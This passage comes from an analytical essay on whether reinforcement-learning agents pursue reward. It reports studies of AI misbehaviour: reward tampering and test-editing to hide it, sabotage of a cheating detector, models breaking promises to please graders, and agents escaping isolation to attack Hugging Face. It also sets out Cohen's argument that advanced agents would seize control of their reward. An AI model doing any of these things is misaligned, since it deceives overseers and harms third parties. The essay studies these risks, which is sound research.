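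Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the program that predicted future reward gave the highest value to standing beside the wall and no noticeable weight to the coin. A reward optimizer would therefore have stayed beside the wall. Training had tied the agent's actions and its reward predictions to different substitutes for the coin.

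In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. This behavior resembles that of Mill's miser, who comes to want money for its own sake rather than for what it can buy.

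These agents might have no goals at all, only learned responses. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if it is following arbitrary rules. On a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent that went to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and under 7% for an agent that got stuck. The test therefore separates wrong goals from incompetence in an easy case, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

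The experiments refute the idea that an agent trained by reward must want reward, but they are weaker evidence that more capable agents won't want it. The CoinRun agent was a small network that saw only the game's screen. It could not tamper with its reward and probably had no idea that it was receiving one. Its mistake was also easy to prevent. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent find coins anywhere. But that agent may have learned to want coins, which is different from wanting reward.

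### Butler and reinforcement hedonism

Turner's argument is close to Butler's point that eating is pleasant because people already have an appetite for food. In Turner's example, the robot earns reward because it already responds to trash, and the reward strengthens that response. Both argue that even if pleasure or reward follows every success, we should not conclude that it was the aim.

Both arguments also face the same objection. A person might want food only as a means to pleasure, and a robot might put trash away only because it expects this to bring reward. Such a robot would earn reward in training too, and the reward would strengthen its way of thinking. Turner answers that thoughts about trash are likely to come first, because a robot has to deal with trash before it can know anything about how its trainers reward it. This is plausible for a robot that starts with no knowledge,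 but less convincing for one already trained on text about reinforcement learning.

Turner has an advantage over Butler because experimenters can separate the task from the reward and see what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin, whereas Nozick could only imagine such a test with his experience machine.

Garson's reinforcement hedonism is the view that best fits Turner's account. Turner thinks that reward shapes an agent's goals but that these goals, like the desires Garson describes, may be about anything. Neither thinks that an agent has to believe anything about pleasure or reward for its goals or desires to be shaped this way.

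However, the desires Garson describes fade when the pleasure stops, whereas a trained program's goals can persist without reward. Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it, so nothing that happens afterwards can strengthen or weaken its goals. The CoinRun agent could run past any number of coins and still head for the end of the level. In this respect it is more like a person whose desires were fixed in childhood than like Garson's hedonist.

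Even if training continues, goals don't automatically fade without reward. In the simple update above, a reward of 0 multiplies the change by 0, so the probability of going left stays at 0.73. It falls only if the program compares each reward with a predicted reward. If the predicted reward is 1 and the actual reward is 0, the multiplier is −1, the two scores move towards each other by 0.27 each, and the probability of going left drops to about 0.61. Dopamine dips similarly when a monkey's expected juice fails to arrive. A version of reinforcement hedonism is therefore true of some programs, but only while they are training.

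### Agents that plan for reward

In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay limiting its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train an agent without giving it a model of the world to plan with. The limit matters because some agents choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring. AlphaZero, for example, searches through possible moves and favours those that lead to the best predicted result. Its search never leads it to tamper with its score, but only because its model of the world contains nothing except a board and pieces.

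The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent invented by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all of them. It gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe. Among programs that fit everything AIXI has seen, each extra bit of length halves the weight. No real computer could do all this, but AIXI gives theorists a precise model of an agent that does pursue reward.

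Hibbard (2014) reports in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that Hutter discussed in 2005 whether an AI that gets its reward from people might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. Hibbard admits that his own 2001 proposal has a similar flaw. Rewarding AI for the happiness it recognised in people's faces and voices, as he had suggested, could lead it to alter people so that they always looked happy. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek unlimited power, including over people, to control their own reward.

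In "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving theoretical agents a delusion box, a device that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent decide what it will observe. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.6 per step without the box and 1 per step with it. An agent that maximises reward will use the box. So will an agent whose goal is to observe that it has succeeded, and so will one whose only goal is to predict its observations correctly, since it can make them all the same. An agent that seeks knowledge will not use the box, because the box can't provide any new information about the world.

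The delusion box resembles Nozick's experience machine, except that the agent's aims determine whether it plugs in. An agent that cares only about its own inputs, whether rewards or other signs of success, plugs in, while one that cares about something outside itself has a reason to refuse. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes this kind of tampering, in which an agent corrupts the information its reward depends on, from changing the rule that turns that information into reward. It proposes agent designs in which neither kind of tampering would serve the agent's goals.

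Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but replies that its inventor defined it as a reward maximiser. Turner says he knows of no reason to think that training real systems for longer would make them more like AIXI. This is a fair answer to anyone who uses AIXI to predict what an ordinary network will pursue, but it doesn't cover agents that engineers deliberately build to plan for reward.

### A simple algorithm can train a reward-seeker

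The writer Gwern Branwen argues that Turner's conclusion may not hold even for model-free training, because a simple training method can produce an agent that itself uses a more sophisticated method.

His example has two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A basic network trained with a policy-gradient method learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left and gets no reward, which agrees with Turner. But suppose the network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards, and its trainers occasionally swap the levers during training. It will learn to detect the swaps, and even once its weights are frozen, it will change levers after a few failures.

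The number of failures the network should wait for before changing levers depends on the odds. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has just swapped them. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so it multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four. A network that has learned to play well will therefore change levers after the fourth failure. In effect, it treats reward as information about the world and uses that information to get more reward.

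Gwern also uses Turner's evolution example to argue against him. Evolution cannot plan, but it produced people who plan, for example when they want to win at Go. So a training method that contains no goals can still produce an agent with goals.

The example proves that a training method's simplicity does not limit what it can produce. It doesn't quite show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Pulling the right lever is the same thing as getting the reward here, so the network has no task it could do without reward. To find out what the network pursues, an experimenter would have to give the levers another purpose, such as feeding a dog, and then let the network choose between feeding the dog and receiving a 1 in its record.

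### Cohen's argument that advanced agents would seize their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its reward even if its designers knew exactly how to measure what they wanted. Cohen explains their thought experiment in Hear This Idea. Imagine a magic box whose screen shows, as a number from 0 to 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the screen and sends the number to an agent as its reward. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

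1. The agent has to work out from experience what produces its reward. It could be the number on the box, or it could be the number that the camera sees.
2. The two have always been the same, so everything the agent has observed fits both hypotheses.
3. The agent can easily test them by holding a piece of paper with "1" on it in front of the camera.
4. The reward goes up to 1, because the camera is what physically delivers the reward.
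5. People would want to take the paper away. An agent that wants to keep its reward at 1 for as long as possible therefore has a reason to stop them, and to gain as much power as it can to protect the camera.

Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its reward depends on what the camera sees, and it must give up one step's reward of 0.6 to run the test. If the paper works, the agent gains 0.4 at every later step. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, so the test is well worth running. For an agent that cares only about the next five steps, the expected gain is 0.2, which is less than the 0.6 it gives up. Cohen therefore thinks that agents with short horizons would be much safer.

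Turner would reply that the agent may never have formed the aim of maximising reward. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen accepts this for an agent that plays only chess, which can earn plenty of reward just by trying to win. But he imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to watch its reward, form theories about what causes it and act on the best one. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward. An agent that found this strategy useful in new games would probably consider it elsewhere.

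Cohen also rejects Turner's appeal to human beings. People might fail to pursue reward because they have innate desires that never came from reward. For example, many people remember feeling attracted to someone before they had any romantic experience. Such desires would support Butler, since they come before the pleasure, but they would also make people poor evidence about agents that learn everything from reward. Turner's side allows for some innate machinery, the circuits that determine what the brain finds rewarding. But those circuits alone would not explain a first attraction, which seems to be a desire for something in particular.

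Cohen's video game example shows that some agents must pay attention to reward, but not that they must want it for its own sake. A person who looks at the score of an unfamiliar game may be using it to learn what counts as winning. If she found that a faulty machine gave her points for kicking it, she might kick it, or she might decide that those points didn't count. Cohen doesn't think her ultimate motive matters much, since an agent that pursues reward for some further reason may be just as dangerous. But it matters a great deal to the motivation claim, because a player who ignores the faulty points is not a reward optimizer, even if she watches the score closely.

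In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, apply the argument to policy. They extend the worry from agents trained by reward to all agents that plan over long periods, and propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones. They doubt that tests would reveal the danger. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers might have to give an AI system an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would.

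This makes the dispute harder to settle by experiment. An agent that expects to lose its reward if caught tampering with the camera will behave like an agent that cares about the world until it can tamper undetected. If the agent knows it is being tested, good behaviour is therefore weak evidence for Turner's view, although tampering would be strong evidence against it.

### What each side has to assume

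Turner has to assume that an agent acquires goals about its tasks before it plans to obtain reward, and that by then these goals are strong enough to resist change. He must also assume that the agent seldom gets to tamper with its reward while its trainers are still updating its weights. If it tampered successfully even a few times, the updates would make it more likely to do so again.

Cohen and colleagues have to assume that training produces an agent that acts on its best theory of where reward comes from. The agent must also be at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, plan rationally under uncertainty, and lose little by experimenting. It must not be strongly biased towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind. Finally, it must be possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward and to outwit the people who try to stop it. Cohen thinks these conditions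 are likely to hold for sufficiently advanced agents, but the CoinRun agent clearly failed one of them, because it was so strongly biased towards running right that it never considered the coin.

The two sides disagree most about agents that learn many different tasks. Turner concedes that broad training might favour thoughts about reward. Suppose an agent learns 100 tasks, including solving mazes and writing sonnets. A thought about mazes helps with only one task, but the thought "do whatever earns reward" could help with all 100, so training might strengthen that thought 100 times as often. But "do what the instructions ask" would also help with every task, as long as trainers reward agents for following instructions. Which of the two an agent learns may depend on how often its trainers reward it for something they did not ask for.

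## What language models trained by reward pursue, 2024 to 2026

Trainers often reward language models for behaviour they did not ask for. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and an automatic grader checks the function on five lists. The model can write code that recognises those five lists and returns a stored answer for each. The grader gives this code full marks, and the next update makes the model more likely to write code like this again.

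### Specification gaming and reward tampering

The stored answers are a case of specification gaming, which means earning a high score through an unintended solution to the task as specified. Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that produces the reward. A model would be tampering if it edited the grader's code so that every function got full marks. Researchers often call both "reward hacking", so a report that models hack their rewards may refer only to specification gaming.

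Language models sometimes cheat. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

Cheating does not by itself show that a model wants reward. A model that stores test answers might want reward, but it might instead want the tests to pass or the user to think the work is finished. It might also want nothing, if earlier training updates have made the trick more likely whenever it sees tests.

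Training can also strengthen tampering whatever the model's motive, so a model that tampers with its reward may not be pursuing reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) considers a model that learns to write summaries and also grades them. It can raise its grade by writing better summaries or by marking more generously. If the grade is its reward, generous marking earns more reward and becomes more frequent. The experiments suggest that current models lose this immediate incentive if their grades do not affect their reward. A model that understood its situation might still inflate its grades for another reason, such as to influence whether its developers release it.

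### Anthropic's test of reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested whether learning small dishonesties leads a model to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In an early task, the model earned reward for agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could earn reward by altering a checklist so that unfinished jobs appeared finished. The researchers then gave it a task outside its training, in which it could see and edit the code that calculated its reward.

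A model with training in cheating edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of those 45 trials, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model without that training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the training clearly made reward editing more likely.

Turner gives the result as 8 in 33,000. His total is evidently 32,768 rounded up, and his 8 is close to the 7 trials with a cover-up, so he was probably counting only those. On either count, the model left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials. Turner takes this as support for his view, since a model that pursued reward above all else should edit it whenever it can. His reading is reasonable, but a 2024 model may often have failed to detect the opportunity or predict what an edit would achieve.

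### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and other Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reward on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful plans and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of runs.

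A desire for reward might explain the sabotage, since a good detector would make cheating harder, but not why the model would help strangers with harmful plans, which brought it no reward. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad behavior, so that rewarding it for cheating also strengthened that behavior.

They tested this explanation by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. The models trained with and without this permission earned reward for the same tricks, so the rewards alone did not determine how each one turned out. Similarly, a child who bluffs at cards because the rules allow it learns something different from a child who lies to win. Højmark and colleagues call giving permission a partial remedy, because models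 trained this way can still generalise badly.

### What Turner has withdrawn

Some people thought the spread of cheating among language models refuted Turner's 2022 essay. He replied that his argument was about agents that want the reward signal itself, while almost all the cheating they had in mind is specification gaming. He still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that a reward function usually does not describe what its designer or the agent values. He also expects, as before, that ordinary training by reward will not produce systems that mainly pursue reward.

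However, he has withdrawn his argument that an agent would form other goals before it could learn about reward. A language model has already learned about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Its reasoning may therefore involve reward from the start, and updates can strengthen that reasoning.

Turner gives two more reasons why he thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. A model may have learned the idea that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and may pursue reward itself because it believes it is a clever AI system. Deliberately making a reward optimizer also looks easy now, perhaps by instructing a model to maximise its reward and then training it on the results.

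He has also said what would count against his prediction. A credible published result would have to show a model choosing reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that taught the model to maximise reward. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by changing a stored score or deceiving whoever assigns it.

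Turner also predicts that such a motive would come largely from text saying that AI systems seek reward. To refute this second prediction, researchers would also have to find the result in a model that had never read about AI, or have other good evidence that the model was not imitating what it had read.

### Several motives that fit the same training

In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a way to predict the motives of trained AI systems. A later restatement, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes training as a process that selects among "cognitive patterns", meaning anything inside the AI that drives its behaviour, such as a goal or a habit. If a pattern makes the AI act in ways that lead training to select that pattern, it will influence what the AI does after release. Predicting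 the AI's motives therefore means working out which patterns would get themselves selected in this way.

At least three kinds of pattern would do this:

- A fitness-seeker wants to gain influence over the released system for its own sake, or wants something closely connected with that, such as reward.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, and seeks influence because it will need power to get it.
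- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering users and storing test answers.

All three would store the answers to the five sorting tests, but they might behave very differently if a company later deployed them without supervision. The schemer might disable oversight systems, while the kludge might keep flattering people. A fitness-seeker that pursued only reward would have no obvious aim if it predicted that nothing it did would earn any.

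Sober and Wilson thought that natural selection would favour an altruistic mother over a hedonistic one because the altruist needs one fewer belief. In training language models, an extra belief about what earns reward may be an advantage. A model that infers what each grader rewards can adjust to an unfamiliar grader, while a model that is a kludge of learned habits can use only those habits. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further training, partly because it works in many environments. But a model that guesses wrongly about its grader will do worse than one that simply does the task.

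Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who worry about reward-seekers should take similar motives just as seriously. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode (its current attempt at a task). An AI that cares about a slightly different kind of success might pose different risks.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current systems try to appear to have performed well, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. It attributes much of this behaviour to a messy mix of motives and does not regard it as intentional sabotage. An experimenter could distinguish wanting to look successful from wanting reward by giving a model an impossible task and leading it to believe that the grader rewards admitting failure. A model that wanted reward would admit failure, while one that wanted to look successful might claim to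 have finished.

The behavioral selection model leaves out important influences. An AI might change its aims by reflecting on them, as people do. According to the restatement, much human motivation also comes from culture rather than natural selection, and AI systems will probably develop something similar once they can remember more and communicate better. Their motives could then change after release.

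### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs about what their graders reward and observed whether their behaviour changed too. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. The experiment worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an imaginary world. In this world OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
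2. The researchers trained one copy of the model they were testing on these documents. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader and the other party had swapped preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no examples of obedient AI systems to imitate. The researchers included a second party because, in their early experiments, a model that learned that the grader liked something often inferred that users or the company liked it too. It might then do what the grader wanted in order to please the user.

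Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed the contrast between the grader and the user and chose the user's preferred style because it thought it was being tested.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most comparisons, it correctly identified the party the model had been trained to please. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four sets of tasks.

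They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and without safety training. They began with trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions sided with the grader more often against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. If the later versions had only learned the documents better, those choices should have changed as well.

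A more serious test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing a programming task. It broke the promise in the following share of trials:

| What the model believed | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
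| The grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |

The difference in promise-breaking rates between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late version. Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late version. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

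Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by changing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. The trained gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than those methods.

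These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's preferences. But the evidence about how this develops during training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

The experiment does not establish the motivation claim either, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both ultimate and instrumental desires. An employee who changes his style to suit each new manager may want approval for its own sake or as a way to keep his salary.

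### What models write about reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some write about reward. In one example, which Højmark and colleagues picked because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number, but other text in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as whether someone is grading the answer. It found that this reasoning increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment.

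Turner points out that such reasoning can mean several things. If a model writes, "To get a high reward, I should make the tests pass," it may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well, as a pupil might talk about getting full marks. It may be repeating the way people write about AI. Or it may be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from o3's reasoning. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* doubts that the transcripts OpenAI published show metagaming. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* responds to people who worried less because they thought o3 was only seeking reward in the current episode, and says the right interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". This is the more cautious view, since a model that wanted reward only as a means to another goal might write the same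 things.

A model may also try to satisfy a grader without mentioning it. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%, so they must sometimes have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of reasoning about a grader in around 5% of training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

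Changing that internal activity provides stronger evidence than a written remark because it can show whether the activity affects behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward, which shows that the representation affects its behaviour. But a model can use information about its grader without pursuing reward for its own sake.

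### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' motives.

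Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR used an AI system to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The main motive was to learn how the scorer worked for about 60% of them, and to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts for roughly 30%. METR did not check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

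The agents' interest in the scorer resembles a desire for reward, but passing a test is not necessarily a reward that changes a model's weights, and an agent may want to pass because it regards passing as its task. An agent given an impossible task cannot complete it honestly, so its attempts to cheat do not show that it would prefer a pass to a completed task.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. One reasoned that it had little left to gain and that the sacrifice was therefore rational. Others recognised that helping would not benefit them but helped anyway, and several wrote that they were being altruistic. Their reasoning is open to the same doubts as any other model's, but it counts against the idea that each agent wanted only its own score.

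### Whether any model has passed Turner's test

The promise experiment comes closest to Turner's test. When the late version of o3 believed the grader rewarded honesty, it had to give up either the reward or the task. It kept its promise, choosing the reward, in 91% of trials, well above Turner's threshold of 70%.

However, the early version also kept its promise in 76% of trials when it believed that the grader rewarded keeping it, and in 60% when it believed that the grader rewarded breaking it. A model could therefore exceed 70% in such a test just by being honest. The late version is better evidence of reward-seeking because it usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded doing so.

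Even so, the late version did not pass. It was assessed on only two tests of honesty, not a varied range of tasks, and it tried to satisfy the grader without interfering with the reward signal. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* interfered with its reward, but far too rarely to pass, and only after its trainers had deliberately rewarded other kinds of cheating. The Hugging Face agents tried to trick their scorer, but METR's investigation did not establish what they would have done if they could have completed their tasks without getting a pass from the scorer.

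A schemer could also pass Turner's test without wanting reward for its own sake, because it would choose reward over the task if it thought a low score would lead its developers to change it. To rule this out, experimenters could test a model that believed its reward could no longer affect anything else it wanted, for example because its developers were about to delete it. A model with an ultimate desire for reward would still take the reward, while a schemer would have no reason to. But it would be hard to convince the model that its reward had no further effects, just as it was hard for Nozick to convince his readers that the experience machine would work.

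## Whether reward-driven agents serve the social good

If an agent pursues its reward, or something very close to it, whether anyone else benefits depends on how much that reward differs from what its designers intend and from the total reward for everyone its actions affect.

Even with only one agent, the reward can fail to match what the designer wants. Barto thinks the success of reinforcement learning in practice depends strongly on how well the reward expresses the designer's goal. He gives the example of King Midas, who was delighted with his golden touch until it turned his food and his daughter to gold.

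The second gap can arise even if every agent does exactly what its designer wants. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each trains a program to pump as much water as possible for her own farm. Both programs work as intended, and together they pump the well dry. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse than if they had all cooperated.

### The weight on another agent's payoff

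The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each program can pump gently or hard, and its own farm's payoff is as follows:

| | The other pumps gently | The other pumps hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pump gently | 3 | 0 |
| Pump hard | 5 | 1 |

A program that counts only its own farm's payoff pumps hard whatever the other program does, because its farm gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other pumps hard. If both pump hard, each farm gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

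Now suppose the designers add the other farm's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to each program's reward. If the other program pumps gently, pumping gently earns 3 + 3w and pumping hard earns 5 + 0w = 5, so pumping gently is better when w is above 2/3. If the other program pumps hard, pumping gently earns 5w and pumping hard earns 1 + w, so pumping gently is better when w is above 1/4. So when w is above 2/3, pumping gently is best whatever the other program does.

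At a smaller weight of w = 1/2, the best response to gentle pumping is to pump hard, which earns 5 rather than 4.5. The best response to hard pumping is to pump gently, which earns 2.5 rather than 1.5. Two equally sympathetic programs can therefore settle into a pattern in which one farm gets all the water. The total is then 5, which is better than the 2 when both pump hard but worse than the 6 when both pump gently.

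Maximising reward does not determine w, the weight given to the neighbour's water. A program can maximise its reward just as well if w is 0, 1 or −1, and at −1 a loss to the neighbour would add as much reward as an equal gain for its own farm. A more capable program may find better ways to get water, but this won't make its reward include the neighbour's water.

Programs that each maximize their own reward can sometimes cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose each pumps gently until the other pumps hard, and from then on always pumps hard. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a program that keeps pumping gently gets 3 at every step, for a return of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. One that pumps hard gets 5 at once and 1 at every later step, for a return of 5 + 9 = 14. Cooperating gives the higher return as long as γ is above 0.5. But each program has to observe what the other did and be able to punish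 it, and both have to learn this strategy.

### Self-interested units with a common reward

Klopf's hedonistic neurons raised the similar question of why self-interested neurons in a single brain should produce anything useful together. *A. G. Barto's Publications* lists two papers on this question, from 1985 and 1986, whose titles describe a network's units as "self-interested".

In the 1985 simulations, each unit learned by trial and error to get more reward. Networks of these units learned to cooperate and solved problems too hard for any unit alone. For example, a simple unit cannot learn to fire only when exactly one of two lights is on, but a small network can.

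The units cooperated because they all received the same reward, which depended on what the whole network did. Each unit could do well only by helping the network do well. In Halévy's terms, this is an unusually complete artificial identification of interests. The experiment shows that self-interested learners can discover how to work together once someone gives them a common interest, but it doesn't show that they would create one themselves.

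Barto's student Robert Crites later applied the same idea to a simulated building with four lifts and ten floors. A separate agent controlled each lift, and all four shared a penalty that depended on how long passengers waited. After 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days on a computer of the time, the agents outperformed the best conventional methods that Barto and Crites knew of. Crites had defined the reward so that it depended on the welfare of people who were not agents in the system.

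### What a team reward leaves unsolved

If the two pumping programs both receive the total as their reward, which is the same as setting w to 1, their interests no longer conflict. Pumping gently raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other program also pumps gently, and from 2 to 5 if it doesn't.

Agents with identical interests can still fail to coordinate. Two robots that meet in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they will collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right, even though neither gains from a collision.

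A team reward can also make it hard for an agent to tell whether its own actions helped. Suppose 100 robots each collect about 10 cans a day and share a reward based on the total, which varies by 50 or more from day to day for reasons beyond their control. If one robot stops working, everyone's reward falls from about 1,000 to about 990, a change that is hard to notice amid the daily variation. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) found that this problem can make large teams do worse than smaller ones. It questions the common assumption that a fully cooperative population always gets the best result, even when its members learn separately.

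One solution is to reward each robot for the difference it makes, which is the total minus what the total would have been without it. A robot that collects 10 cans then gets 1,000 − 990 = 10, and one that stops working gets 0. The robot cannot change the second figure, so whatever raises its reward also raises the total. In simulations of agents collecting tokens on a grid, rewards based on this principle worked better than a shared team reward. However, this method requires estimating what would have happened without each agent, which is much easier in a simulation than in a city.

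A team reward also leaves out the interests of anyone the designer did not count. If two farms' programs share a reward and a third farm draws on the same water, the two programs may cooperate and leave the third farm with no water. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, and this cooperation made the attack worse for its victims.

### Learning to share apples

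In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied social dilemmas in simple video games, where cooperating requires a long series of actions. In one game, two agents each earned a reward of 1 for every apple they collected. They could also fire a beam at each other. Firing earned no reward, but two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its environment, as Silver and colleagues later recommended.

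The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. When apples were scarce, they learned to fire at each other much more often, because an agent that removed its rival could collect all the apples until the rival returned. In a second game, two agents hunted an animal, and a capture earned more if both were nearby. They hunted together more often when this bonus was larger.

Agents with larger neural networks became more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in the hunting game. A larger network made it easier to learn complicated behaviour, such as aiming a beam in the first game and hunting as a pair in the second.

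The following year, Edward Hughes, Leibo and colleagues tried two harder games with five agents each. In Cleanup, apples grew only if an agent cleaned a polluted river, and cleaning earned no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back more slowly as agents picked more of them, and not at all once an area was bare. Selfish agents did badly at both games, neglecting the river in Cleanup and stripping the orchard in Harvest.

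The researchers then made the agents averse to inequality. They reduced an agent's reward when it earned more than the others, which resembles guilt, or less, which resembles envy. Suppose one agent has recently earned 10 and each of the other four has earned 2. It is ahead by 8 on average, so a guilt weight of 0.5 subtracts 4 and leaves it with 6. Guilt helped in Cleanup, where it encouraged agents to do their share of the cleaning. Envy helped in Harvest, because envious agents used their beams on those that took too many apples.

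Envy therefore partly served the purpose Bentham gave the magistrate. But the researchers had written the agents' dislike of inequality into the reward after the selfish agents failed, so the agents did not acquire it by learning to collect apples.

### Rewards based on moral theories

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compared a selfish agent with agents whose rewards came from moral theories. Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds of a game, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The agents could see both players' moves from the previous round.

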